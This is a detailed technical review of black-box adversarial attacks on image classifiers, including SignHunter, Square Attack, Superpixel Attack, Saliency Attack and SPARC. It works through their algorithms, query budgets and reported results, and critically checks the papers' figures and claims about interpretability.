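*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) presents SignHunter, which flips the sign of every value in the perturbation, then of each half, then of each quarter, and so on. It reverts any flip that lowers the loss. Suppose four values have gradients 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the search starts from + + + +. To first order, this perturbation leaves the loss unchanged because the gradients cancel. Flipping all four signs doesn't change the loss either, so SignHunter keeps that flip. Flipping the first half then gives + + − −, the best pattern,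 which raises the loss by 4ε. Flipping the second half would undo that increase, so SignHunter reverts it. The search takes three queries, and it would also take three for 4,000 values divided in the same way, whereas flipping those values one at a time would take thousands.

Real gradients are rarely so regular, but an attack can succeed without getting every sign right. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran FGSM with the correct sign for only the 30% of values with the largest gradients and random signs for the rest. Their models still misclassified about 70% of the images.

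*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposes an attack whose squares have no fixed positions. The attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in each colour channel. At every step it picks a random position, sets a square there to a single random sign per channel, and keeps the new square if it helps. On a 224 × 224 image the first squares are about 50 pixels wide, and later ones are smaller, following a fixed schedule.

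Andriushchenko and colleagues tested how much the shape of the area matters, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. All the variants eventually fooled the network on every image, but the number of queries they needed varied widely.

| Pixels changed in one step | Signs within a colour channel | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent | 401 |
| Scattered at random | All the same | 339 |
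| Square | Independent | 153 |
| Rectangle | All the same | 93 |
| Square | All the same | 73 |

Their explanation starts from the first layer of a convolutional network, where each filter processes a small window of pixels. A filter can respond most strongly when its whole window changes. With 3 × 3 windows and a total area of 256 pixels, a 16 × 16 square contains 196 complete windows, a 4 × 64 strip contains 124, and scattered pixels contain almost none.

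This argument favors compact areas regardless of what the photograph shows. Superpixels are a grouping that depends on the image, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had listed as an open question whether such a grouping could replace their equal-sized pieces.

### The algorithm

Oe and colleagues call their procedure versatile search, because it works with areas of any shape. The loss is the margin with its sign reversed. The attack runs as follows:

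1. Set every value of the perturbation to +ε.
2. Flip the whole perturbation to −ε and query the model. There is no earlier loss to compare with, so this flip always stays.
3. Ask SLIC for four segments. Each segment in each colour channel is one area, which makes 12 areas.
4. Draw one of the areas at random, flip the sign of the perturbation inside it and query the model. Keep the flip unless the loss falls.
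5. When every area has had one turn, ask SLIC for four times as many segments and go back to the fourth step.
6. When the queries run out, return the perturbation with the highest loss.

Because of the second step, the search never queries the model on the image with +ε everywhere, so it effectively starts from −ε. The published procedure also keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, whereas Square Attack and SignHunter stop as soon as they succeed.

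Here is one round on an image with a single colour channel and four segments, whose gradients sum to 5, −2, 1 and −4. We treat the loss as linear and measure its change from the original image in units of ε.

| Trial | Signs | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | − − − − | 0 | |
| Flip segment A | + − − − | 10 | Keep |
| Flip segment B | + + − − | 6 | Undo |
| Flip segment C | + − + − | 12 | Keep |
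| Flip segment D | + − + + | 4 | Undo |

The result, + − + −, is the best pattern possible with these segments. The search would then move to smaller segments, where it can separate positive and negative gradients that cancel out within the larger ones.

SLIC computes the finer segments from scratch instead of subdividing the coarser ones, so a new segment can cross an old border, with +ε on one side and −ε on the other. Flipping the segment reverses both signs, so the two parts stay opposite. A segment therefore determines which signs change together in one query, but the final perturbation can vary within it, whereas in SAI-FGM the perturbation must be the same throughout each segment.

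The number of queries at each level follows from the number of segments and the three colour channels.

| Segments requested | Queries at this level | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, all channels together | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 |
| 16 | 48 | 61 |
| 64 | 192 | 253 |
| 256 | 768 | 1,021 |

An attack with 100 queries thus ends in the level with 64 segments, after trying 39 of its 192 areas. One with 1,000 queries ends just before completing the level with 256 segments. These segment counts are upper limits, because SLIC may return fewer segments than requested. If a request for 256 produced only 230, that level would end after a total of 943 queries, and the last 57 of the 1,000 would go to the next level, with up to 1,024 segments.

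SLIC runs only four times in 1,000 queries, and Oe and colleagues found that it took a very small share of the total time, most of which was spent running the classifier.

### Colour variation and compactness

The case for superpixels is based on two measures of how an attack divides the image. The first is colour variation. For a segment of n pixels, let dᵢ be the distance in CIELAB between the colour of pixel i and the segment's average colour. The segment's colour variation is

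√(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

and the measure for the whole attack is the average over all the areas it uses. Four grey pixels with lightness 50, 52, 48 and 50 have an average of 50 and a colour variation of √8 / 4, or about 0.7. Four pixels with lightness 20, 20, 80 and 80 have the same average and a colour variation of 15.

The formula divides by n outside the square root, so it equals the ordinary standard deviation divided by √n. A segment four times as large with the same spread of colours gets half the score, so the measure compares divisions fairly only when their segments are similar in size.

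Compactness compares a segment's area with that of a circle that has the same perimeter:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle scores 1. Oe and colleagues take the perimeter to be the number of pixels on the segment's boundary, so a square of 16 × 16 pixels has a perimeter of 60 and scores 0.89, while a strip of 4 × 64 pixels has a perimeter of 132 and scores 0.18. The measure for the whole attack is again an average, but with more weight on larger areas.

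Segments that follow the colours closely tend to sprawl, and compact squares mix colours wherever an edge runs through them. The SLIC weight α sets the trade-off between uniform colour and compact shape.

Oe and colleagues tested which segment properties help the attack by varying α over ten values from −1,000 to 1,000, each with and without a requirement that segments be connected. (A negative α makes distant pixels count as more similar, which can produce scattered groups.) Some settings gave identical segments. For each division, they ran the same search against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet images, with 500 queries per image. The attack succeeded most often with segments that were both compact and low in colour variation.

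At α = 1,000 the segments are plain squares, so this experiment also compares superpixels with squares under the same search procedure. This makes it the clearest evidence that following the colours helps. But it covers only one model, and changing α changes both colour variation and compactness, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### Results on 19 models

The main test used 19 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark and model library for adversarial robustness. Eighteen were trained to resist attacks, and the other is the standard ResNet-50 from PyTorch. The 19 include convolutional networks and vision transformers. Oe and colleagues attacked 5,000 images with ε = 4/255 and compared Superpixel Attack with the Parsimonious Attack, Square Attack, SignHunter and its later variant, Accelerated SignHunter.

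The reported gains compare Superpixel Attack with the best rival on each model, which is stricter than using one rival for all of them. The gain in success rate averaged 1.65 percentage points at 100 queries and 2.10 at 1,000. The table shows the success rates in per cent for four of the models.

| Model | Queries | Parsimonious | Square | SignHunter | Superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100 | 33.92 | 47.56 | 50.08 | 47.52 |
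| Standard ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 72.04 | 84.64 | 80.80 | 87.28 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 100 | 52.08 | 51.50 | 52.58 | 56.06 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 58.60 | 58.72 | 54.92 | 61.98 |
| Robust ViT-S + ConvStem | 100 | 31.16 | 30.10 | 31.40 | 33.48 |
| Robust ViT-S + ConvStem | 1,000 | 35.50 | 35.30 | 32.68 | 37.58 |
| Robust Swin-L | 100 | 24.16 | 23.36 | 24.62 | 26.06 |
| Robust Swin-L | 1,000 | 28.18 | 27.44 | 25.86 | 29.90 |

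Superpixel Attack came first on all 19 models at 1,000 queries and on 18 of them at 100. The exception was the standard ResNet-50, where SignHunter led by 2.52 points according to Oe and colleagues, though the rates in the table differ by 2.56.

Stripes may explain the exception. Andriushchenko and colleagues found ordinary convolutional networks particularly sensitive to thin stripes, which is why Square Attack starts with them. According to Oe and colleagues, SignHunter divides the image into horizontal bands. After 63 queries it uses 64 bands, each three or four rows high on a 224 × 224 image. The Parsimonious Attack, which uses blocks rather than stripes, was far behind on this model at 100 queries.

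The bands could also explain why SignHunter was the best rival on every model at 100 queries but fell behind at 1,000. After 511 queries it uses 512 bands, which are less than one row high and so very far from compact. The Parsimonious Attack is slower to start, because it has to measure up to 192 blocks in its first pass and 100 queries stop it about half-way. At 1,000 queries it was the best rival, or tied for best, on 17 of the 19 models.

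These explanations suggest that the order and size of the steps matter as well as their shape. The main test can't separate these effects, because Superpixel Attack differs from the attacks it was compared with in both its segments and its search procedure. Running versatile search with squares on all 19 models would show how much of the 2.10 points comes from the superpixels.

Oe and colleagues used a single random seed, 0, for all of these experiments. The order of the flips is random, so a second run with a different seed would give slightly different rates. The order affects each image separately, so most of this variation should average out over 5,000 images, and a lead on all 19 models is unlikely to be due to chance. But without repeated runs, we can't tell whether a difference of half a point between two models' gains is real or just random variation.

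### Leaving out the images that were wrong anyway

The success rates in the table include images that the model misclassified even without an attack. The share of correct predictions that the attack overturned is the success rate minus the model's error rate on unattacked images, all divided by its accuracy on those images.

The benchmark's accuracies on unattacked images are about 52.9% for the robust ResNet-18 and 76.5% for the standard ResNet-50. The ResNet-18 therefore misclassifies about 47.1% of images before the attack. Superpixel Attack raises this to 61.98% with 1,000 queries. That increase of 14.9 points is about 28% of the images the model originally classified correctly (14.9 / 52.9). The other figures below are calculated the same way, assuming that both sets of 5,000 images are equally difficult.

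| Model | Queries | Overturned by the best rival | Overturned by Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18 | 100 | 10% (SignHunter) | 17% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 22% (Square Attack) | 28% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100 | 35% (SignHunter) | 31% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 80% (Square Attack) | 83% |

The recomputed rates make the robust ResNet-18 look less vulnerable and the advantage of superpixels on it look larger. Most of the model's 62% rate came from its own mistakes, and the attack overturned only a little over a quarter of its correct predictions. At 1,000 queries, the lead over Square Attack is 3.26 points, or 163 of the 5,000 images. Square Attack overturned about 580 correct predictions, so 163 more is an improvement of 28%. On the standard ResNet-50, the lead is 132 images, an improvement of only 4% on Square Attack's total of about 3,060.

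Superpixels therefore help an attacker modestly against ordinary models and more against models that resist attacks. All these rates are for attacks with a limited number of queries, and an attacker with access to gradients may well do better.

### A perturbation that covers the whole image

Superpixel Attack ends up changing nearly every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε. The exceptions are values close to black or white, where clipping limits the change. For example, a stored value of 2 can fall by only two levels before it reaches 0. The perturbation covers practically the entire image, including the background, and a map of its magnitude would be almost flat. So although the attack uses superpixels at almost every step, it produces no concentrated perturbation to interpret.

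The signs vary from place to place, but a sign gives only the direction of a change. Many of the signs may not matter, given how well FGSM worked with random signs on 70% of the values.

The record of the search is more informative than its result. Each query after the first compares two images that differ in one segment and one colour channel, so the change in the loss measures how much the sign of the perturbation in that segment matters at that point in the search. Someone who saved these changes would get a score for every segment tried, without extra queries. The score would measure susceptibility to a small adversarial change that leaves the segment's content visible.

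A score based only on accepted flips would be misleading, so a useful record has to include rejected flips and the size of their effect. In the example with four segments, the search accepted the flips of A and C, whose gradients sum to 5 and 1. It rejected the flip of D, whose gradients sum to −4, because D already had the right sign. But flipping D changed the loss by 8ε, compared with only 2ε for C.

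Even a complete record can depend on the order of the flips. In that example the order makes no difference, because the loss is linear. Moon and colleagues construct a case with two pixels and the loss log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)), where both pixels start at −1 and can move to +1. The pixels have the same influence, but whichever moves first raises the loss by 0.57 and the second raises it by 1.43, so the record would make the later pixel look two and a half times as important. The same can happen with a confident classifier, whose scores may barely change with the first few flips and then shift quickly near the border between two labels.

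The schedule also distorts the results. Large segments always come before small ones, so a successful early flip can be credited with an effect that comes from a small patch inside the segment. Some areas are never tested before the queries run out. With 100 queries, 153 of the 192 areas at the 64-segment level are missing from the record, and the random draw alone determines which ones. Repeating the search with different random orders and averaging the changes for each area would even out the draw, but each repetition would need a full set of queries, and every run would still go from coarse to fine.

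## Ranking segments first, then attacking the top ones

Superpixel Attack tries the parts of an image in random order, so many of its queries test areas that hardly affect the loss. Saliency Attack and SPARC first identify areas that look promising, then change only those. Saliency Attack finds its region with a separate network that doesn't use the classifier, so this step needs no queries. SPARC needs queries to find its areas because it hides parts of the image and checks the classifier's scores.

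### How Saliency Attack finds its region

An attacker with gradients could rank pixels by how fast the class score changes with each one. Dai and colleagues noticed that the highest-ranked pixels roughly cover the main object in the photograph. A salient object detector can find that object without gradients, so Saliency Attack uses one to mark the object's region.

The detector gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the attack may change any pixel that scores at least 0.1. This threshold is low, so the allowed region is large. Attacks that used the whole region changed about 35% of the average image.

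### How it refines the perturbation

Each pixel in the region ends up with a change of −ε, 0 or +ε. The search works like this:

1. Resize the image to 256 × 256 pixels and divide it into blocks 16 pixels wide. Only the parts of blocks inside the salient region count.
2. Add +ε to one block and query the model, then do the same with −ε. Record the better result and repeat this for every block.
3. Sort the blocks by the loss they produced, and accept the best one if it improves on the current loss.
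4. Split the accepted block into smaller ones, flip the sign in each, and keep the best flip if the loss rises. Continue with smaller and smaller blocks, down to single pixels if that still helps.
5. Return to the next-best block and treat it in the same way.
6. When no blocks remain, start again with initial blocks half as wide.

The attack stops as soon as the label changes or the queries run out. (The published pseudocode compares the next-best block's old score with a loss that already includes the best block. No block could pass that test, so the actual program presumably measures each block again.)

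A region covering 35% of the image touches at least 90 of the 256 blocks, so the second step alone takes 180 queries or more. But the perturbation stays small because the search starts from an unaltered image, adds one block at a time and stops at the first success. Flipping the sign of a pixel's perturbation never removes it, so the perturbed area depends on how many initial blocks the attack accepts. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the average perturbation covered 3.4% of the image, or about nine blocks.

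### Success, visibility and queries

Dai and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network with ε = 0.05 on 10,000 ImageNet images. They measured how visible the changes were with most apparent distortion (MAD), an image-quality score that came closest to human judgement in an earlier study of adversarial images. They treated a MAD of 30 or less as imperceptible, a threshold they chose by looking at examples, and counted only successes within it in their "true" success rate. The table gives the results for 10,000 queries.

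| Attack | Success | True success | Area changed | ℓ2 | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100% | 22.2 | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious, salient region only | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 13.5 | 45.4 |
| Square | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 25.4 | 57.7 |
| Square, salient region only | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 14.6 | 38.7 |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 3.6 | 12.6 |

Confining the older attacks to the salient region lowered their success rates by only a few points, but most of their perturbations remained visible. The Parsimonious Attack's true success rate fell slightly. So the region can't be the main reason Saliency Attack's perturbations are hard to see. Dai and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 images by running the same search with and without restricting it to the region.

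| Where the search may change pixels | Success | True success | Area changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% | 1,958 |
| Whole image | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% | 2,563 |
| Outside the salient region | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% | 3,128 |

When the search could use the whole image, it still changed only 4.2% of it, often in the same places. Restricting the search to the salient region saved about a quarter of the queries and made the changes somewhat less visible. Searching only outside that region worked less well, even though the area is nearly twice as large, so the salient objects were more susceptible for their size. But the attack fooled the network on 78.2% of images without changing the salient region.

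The initial block size also affects where the perturbation concentrates. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, blocks 128 pixels wide led to a perturbation over a dog's face, while blocks 32 or 16 pixels wide led to one on its ear.

Keeping an attack hard to see takes many more queries than only changing the label. On Inception v3 with the same ε, Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of the correctly classified images that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried, with an average of 197 queries, a tenth of what Saliency Attack used. In the 2023 journal version, Dai and colleagues also compare query counts under the MAD threshold and report an advantage for their attack.

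The small perturbations were also harder for software to detect. Feature Squeezing, a defence that compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying the image, detected 21.2% of Saliency Attack's images and 47.8% of Square Attack's. A network trained to recognise adversarial images detected 50.4% and 85.4%, respectively. Dai and colleagues left tests on adversarially trained classifiers for future work.

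### How SPARC ranks segments

SPARC divides the image with QuickShift and asks the classifier itself which segments matter. Ho and colleagues define the importance of a segment S as its occlusion drop, the fall in the class score when the attacker hides it:

φ(S) = f(image) − f(image without S)

Here f is the score of the label the model predicts for the unaltered image. Measuring the drop for each of K segments takes K + 1 queries.

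Hiding one segment at a time can miss evidence that appears in two places, because the other place still supports the label. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many random parts of the image at once. Their method multiplies the image by a random mask, which blacks out some areas and keeps others, and reads the class score. After many masks, each pixel λ gets the score

S(λ) = E[f(image × M) | M(λ) = 1]

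where M is the random mask and M(λ) = 1 means that the mask keeps the pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. SPARC keeps or hides whole segments instead, so each mask is a list of K zeros and ones.

Suppose an image has three segments: a dog's face, its body and some grass. The model's score for "dog" depends on which parts of the dog are visible, and the grass makes no difference.

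| Visible parts of the dog | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Face and body | 0.9 |
| Face only | 0.8 |
| Body only | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 |

If every mask keeps each segment with probability one half, the two measures come out as follows.

| Segment | Occlusion drop | RISE score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 |
| Body | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Grass | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.575 |

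Both measures rank the segments in the same order but give very different proportions. A useless segment has an occlusion drop of zero, while its RISE score equals the average score over all masks. The difference matters because SPARC divides its budget in proportion to importance. With occlusion drops, the face would get 75% of the budget, the body 25% and the grass nothing. With raw RISE scores, the shares would be 39%, 34% and 26%, so the attack would hardly be concentrated. Subtracting the lowest RISE score from each segment's score first would bring the grass back to zero. Ho and colleagues mention "normalized confidence" but don't specify how they normalise it or combine the two measures.

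### How many masks a ranking needs

RISE estimates its averages by sampling, so the result depends on the number of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for a VGG16 network and 8,000 for a ResNet-50, and some of their maps were still noisy.

With that many masks, the ranking is useful. Petsiuk and colleagues tested it by removing pixels from most to least important and plotting the class score against the share of pixels removed. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so the area under the curve is small. On ResNet-50, the area was 0.108 for RISE and 0.142 for a method that slides a single masking square across the image.

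SPARC can't use close to 8,000 masks, because it needed only 72 queries on average for an untargeted attack, including those for the saliency map. Ho and colleagues don't report the number of masks, but if it is the same for every image, it must be below 72. Measuring the occlusion drop for 200 segments would also take too many queries, at 201.

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks. Suppose the class score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across masks. With 50 masks, about 25 keep any given segment, so the typical error of its average is 0.3/√25 = 0.06. With 8,000 masks, the error is about 0.005. A segment that dominates the prediction would still stand out with 50 masks, but the order of segments whose true averages differ by a few hundredths would be largely random.

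Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately avoided superpixels, which they blame for the weaker maps of LIME, an earlier explanation method. Their own masks start as a random 7 × 7 grid, which they enlarge smoothly to avoid sharp edges around the hidden areas. Masks made of whole segments reintroduce those edges.

### Sharing out the budget

SPARC's untargeted attack starts with an ℓ1 budget B of 20. A segment with weight w and n pixels gets the share B × w, spread evenly over its pixels, so each pixel changes by

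δ = B × w / n

Here is the allocation for three segments, counting a single colour channel.

| Segment | Weight | Pixels | Share of the budget | Change per pixel | Brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 2,000 | 6 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 500 | 4 | 0.008 | 2.0 |

The ℓ2 norm of this perturbation is √(1,000 × 0.01² + 2,000 × 0.003² + 500 × 0.008²) = √0.15, or about 0.39. Segment B has a higher weight than C but changes less per pixel because it is four times as large.

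SPARC applies these changes to groups of segments, starting with the most important, and stops as soon as the label changes. Each group is 5% of the segments or two segments, whichever is more. In the example, the attack would change A and B together, and would leave C alone if this changed the label.

Dividing by n, the number of pixels in a segment, makes sense. Let G be the sum of the gradients in a segment. To first order, the perturbation that raises the loss most for a given ℓ2 norm changes each segment in proportion to G/n. SPARC's formula uses w in place of G, so the allocation is ideal if the importance of a segment is proportional to the size of its G. But w measures the effect of removing the segment entirely, which can differ a lot from the effect of a tiny change, which G measures. The weights also don't indicate whether to brighten or darken a segment, and the printed formula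 gives only positive changes. The attack presumably tries both directions, which takes more queries.

If the ℓ1 phase fails, SPARC applies stronger changes to the top 5% of segments under an ℓ2 budget, also set at 20. The paper gives these changes as "δi · δi", which squares the earlier change. On a scale from 0 to 1, squaring makes a change weaker (0.01 becomes 0.0001), so the formula is probably a misprint.

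### Checking the norms

Ho and colleagues argue that the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm grows like √K, where K is the effective number of segments changed. If K segments of n pixels all change by c, the ℓ1 norm is nKc and the ℓ2 norm is √(nK) × c, so the ratio is √(nK). For four segments of 500 pixels, the ratio is about 45, rather than the 2 that √K gives. The ℓ2 norm still grows more slowly than the ℓ1 norm as the attack adds segments, but this is true of any added pixels, so it isn't an advantage of superpixels.

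The paper also claims that attacking the most important segments first reduces the number of queries from the order of K to the order of m, the small number of segments that the attack changes. This leaves out the queries needed to rank the segments. Measuring the occlusion drop for every segment already takes K + 1 queries, so the reduction is only possible with a rougher ranking from fewer masks.

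Another problem is the average ℓ2 norm of 2.622 that Ho and colleagues report for untargeted attacks. An ℓ1 budget of 20, spread evenly over m pixels, gives an ℓ2 norm of 20/√m. To reach 2.622, the whole budget would have to be spread over only 58 pixels. Even if each colour channel had its own budget of 20, the limit would be about 175 pixels. When an Inception v3 input is divided into 200 segments, the average segment has 447 pixels.

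The ℓ1 phase alone therefore can't explain the reported norm unless the segments are tiny or the attack applies its budget repeatedly. The ℓ2 phase could explain it, because if one image in eight used the full ℓ2 budget of 20, those images alone would bring the average to 2.5. They would also look bad, since if the top segments cover 5% of the image, an ℓ2 norm of 20 means changing every value in them by about 44 brightness levels. The distribution of the norms, or the share of images that needed the ℓ2 phase, would settle this, but the paper gives only averages.

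### The pool of directions for targeted attacks

Hiding segments shows which ones support the current label, but reveals little about how to produce a particular wrong label. For targeted attacks, SPARC subtracts the original image from each of a set of target-class images and uses the differences and their negatives as candidate directions. If the target is "wolf", a direction might shift a segment towards the colours that a wolf photograph has in the same place.

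SPARC adds directions to the pool when progress stalls and removes unused ones after each iteration. The ℓ1 budget rises to 100. The search ends when it exceeds 20,000 queries or 100 iterations. The attacker needs a supply of target images, which an untargeted attack does not require.

### SPARC's reported results

Ho and colleagues compared SPARC with other superpixel attacks on an Inception v3 network, using 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classifies correctly. In untargeted attacks, SPARC succeeded on 99.6% of images, compared with 87.5% for Saliency Attack, 87.2% for Superpixel Attack and 67.4% for a version of Dong and colleagues' attack with momentum.

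A separate comparison covers attacks that don't use segments. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes SimBA as adding or subtracting a randomly chosen direction at each step. EigenBA (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, 2020) chooses its directions using a second network whose parameters the attacker knows. BABIES-DCT (Tran, Lu and Zhang, *Exploiting the Local Parabolic Landscapes of Adversarial Losses*, 2022) adds wave patterns that run across the whole image.

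| Attack | Untargeted success | Queries | ℓ2 | Targeted success | Queries | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 96.5% | 997 | 3.957 | 63.4% | 5,075 | 8.422 |
| SimBA | 99.0% | 1,433 | 3.958 | 74.4% | 5,762 | 8.424 |
| EigenBA | 98.6% | 383 | 3.622 | 80.6% | 2,730 | 7.926 |
| Square | 92.9% | 1,100 | 5.0 | 78.0% | 16,746 | 3.0 |
| BABIES-DCT | 87.9% | 1,907 | 5.0 | 99.2% | 9,429 | 12.0 |
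| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.622 | 65.7% | 1,614 | 0.482 |

On these figures, SPARC is the best untargeted attack in every column. Its targeted attack fails on about a third of images but uses the fewest queries and by far the smallest perturbations.

The targeted norm is surprisingly small. Any targeted success is also an untargeted success, since the label has changed. If both tests used the same 1,000 images, the untargeted attack could have found equally small perturbations for 657 of them, with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.482, yet its own average is more than five times as large. The pool of directions may be a better way to search than the importance map, but Ho and colleagues don't report an untargeted attack that uses the pool.

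### Where the comparison figures come from

Most of the figures for the other attacks match numbers from earlier papers, often for a different network or measure of success.

| Attack | Figure in the SPARC paper | Earlier figure | Conditions of the earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixel Attack | 0.872 | 87.28% | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries, all images counted |
| Saliency Attack | 0.875 | 87.5% | Inception v3, "true" success at 30,000 queries |
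| Parsimonious, SimBA, EigenBA | 18 figures | 17 of the 18 identical | ResNet-50, at most 10,000 queries |
| Square, untargeted | 0.929, 1,100 queries | 7.1% failures, 1,100 queries | Inception v3, ℓ2 limit of 5 |

The 0.872 for Superpixel Attack very probably comes from Oe and colleagues rather than a new run, since they report 87.28% for the standard ResNet-50, which truncates to 0.872. It would be about 83% without the images the network misclassifies even when they are not attacked, which Ho and colleagues exclude for SPARC.

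Saliency Attack's 87.5% counts only the successes whose perturbations Dai and colleagues consider imperceptible, whereas SPARC's 99.6% counts every success. When every success is counted, Saliency Attack reaches 94.8% with the same 30,000 queries, so the gap on the same measure is 4.8 points rather than 12.1.

Ho and colleagues' figures for the Parsimonious Attack, SimBA and EigenBA match those of Zhou and colleagues, except that SimBA's targeted success rate is 0.744 instead of 0.774, which looks like a copying error. Zhou and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, and they adapted the Parsimonious Attack, which was designed for an ℓ∞ limit, so that it could be compared by ℓ2 norm. SPARC leads SimBA by 0.6 points, or six images in a thousand, but the two were tested on different networks.

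The BABIES-DCT figures are harder to trace. In their supplement, Tran and colleagues report a mean success rate of 91.1% with 2,084 queries for untargeted attacks on Inception v3, across 200 images and 20 random seeds. These results are close to the figures in the SPARC paper but don't match them. The ℓ2 norms of 5.0 and 12.0 equal the limits that Tran and colleagues set. Their search moves to the edge of the permitted range almost at once and stays near it, so these norms don't show how small a successful perturbation could have been. Their targeted attack could use up to 50,000 queries, compared with 20,000 for SPARC. They acknowledge that the waves are noticeable in some images, especially on light backgrounds.

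The 67.4% for Dong and colleagues' attack can't be a white-box result, because that attack succeeded almost every time when it had access to the target network's gradients. The figure may measure transfer from one network to another, which is a different task from SPARC's.

Square Attack offers the fairest comparison, because Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked an Inception v3 network under an ℓ2 limit. Square Attack succeeded less often than SPARC and used 15 times as many queries on average. A few difficult images account for some of the gap in queries, since Square Attack's median was only 385. The improvement would still be large if it holds up. SPARC may well be a strong attack, but a table assembled from several papers can't establish how strong, and tests on a single undefended network can't show whether the result extends to other models.

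### Testing the ranking itself

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the ranking. SPARC also differs from the other attacks in its segments, budgets and stopping rule, and Ho and colleagues report no run that keeps the same segments and weights but assigns the weights to segments at random. If the attack then needed several hundred queries instead of 72, the ranking would explain the difference. If it needed about 72, the attacker could skip the saliency map and the queries used to build it. Replacing the superpixels with squares of similar size would similarly test whether the superpixels matter.

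## Does a concentrated perturbation show what the model depends on?

An attack can save queries by starting with the top-ranked segments, even if the classifier bases its prediction on something else. Ho and colleagues claim that SPARC's perturbations are also interpretable, but whether a perturbation is interpretable depends on what it means for a region to matter.

### Four properties on one picture

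A region can matter to a prediction in at least four senses:

- Hiding the region lowers the score of the predicted label.
- The region keeps the label on its own, with everything else hidden.
- A small, deliberately chosen change inside the region flips the label (susceptibility).
- The prediction on the unaltered image rests on what the region shows (dependence).

An experimenter can test the first three directly. Dependence is harder to test, because it concerns what the classifier would do if the region showed something else that might appear there in an ordinary photograph.

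Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn is divided into four segments: face, body, sky and grass. A hypothetical classifier gives "dog" 5 points for the face and 2 for the body, and subtracts 1 if the sky is black. It gives "wolf" 3 points, plus 300 times the strength of a faint stripe pattern in the grass, which ordinary grass doesn't have. The unaltered photograph therefore scores 7 for "dog" and 3 for "wolf".

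The attacker may change each pixel value by up to four levels out of 255. Painting the faint stripes onto the grass adds 300 × 4/255 = 4.7 points to the "wolf" score, raising it to 7.7, the highest of any class. We assume that changes of this size to the face or the body lower the "dog" score by at most 1 point. Hiding a segment means painting it black.

| Segment | Loss for "dog" when hidden | Keeps "dog" on its own | Small change flips the label | Prediction rests on it |
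|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Body | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Sky | 1 | No | No | No |
| Grass | 0 | No | Yes | No |

The face is the main reason for the prediction and the grass contributes nothing to it, yet a permitted change to the grass can flip the label, while no permitted change to the face can. Blacking out the sky lowers the score by a point only because black is an odd colour for a sky. Replacing it with any ordinary sky would leave the score unchanged.

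A successful perturbation of this picture would be concentrated on the lawn. Someone who treated the perturbation as an explanation of the classifier's decision would conclude that it recognises dogs by the grass they stand on.

### The argument for reading perturbations as explanations

The reasoning behind such explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The attack spent its budget where that moved the score most.
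2. The score moves most where the model depends on the image.
3. So the perturbed segments are the ones the model depends on.

In *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, Rahnama and Tseng build an explanation method called AXAI on the idea that someone who can fool a model "certainly knows what the model may be thinking".

AXAI runs a white-box PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget on the whole image and keeps only the pixels that changed most. It then divides the image into segments with QuickShift and calculates the share of strongly changed pixels in each one. The segments with the highest shares are the explanation. The attack can change any pixel, so the concentration is a result of the attack rather than a constraint placed on it.

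Rahnama and Tseng also tested whether the largest changes cause most of the loss in accuracy. On a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, attacking only the 30% of the input with the largest changes reduced accuracy to 7%, while attacking only the other 70% left it at 88%.

That supports the premise about the budget, but an ℓ2 attack would produce a similar result on any model. Such an attack changes each value roughly in proportion to its gradient. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% account for about 78% of the first-order rise in the loss. Rahnama and Tseng found a nearly normal distribution with heavier tails, which makes the share larger. The stripes on the lawn would pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that the classifier depends on those pixels.

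### When a map chooses the place

In SPARC and Saliency Attack, the saliency map fixes the permitted area before the attack changes a single pixel, so the concentration is an input to the attack and not a finding. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) writes the general form of a localised attack as

x′ = x + N ⊙ M

where N is the noise, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. With a mask over the sky, every successful perturbation would be in the sky.

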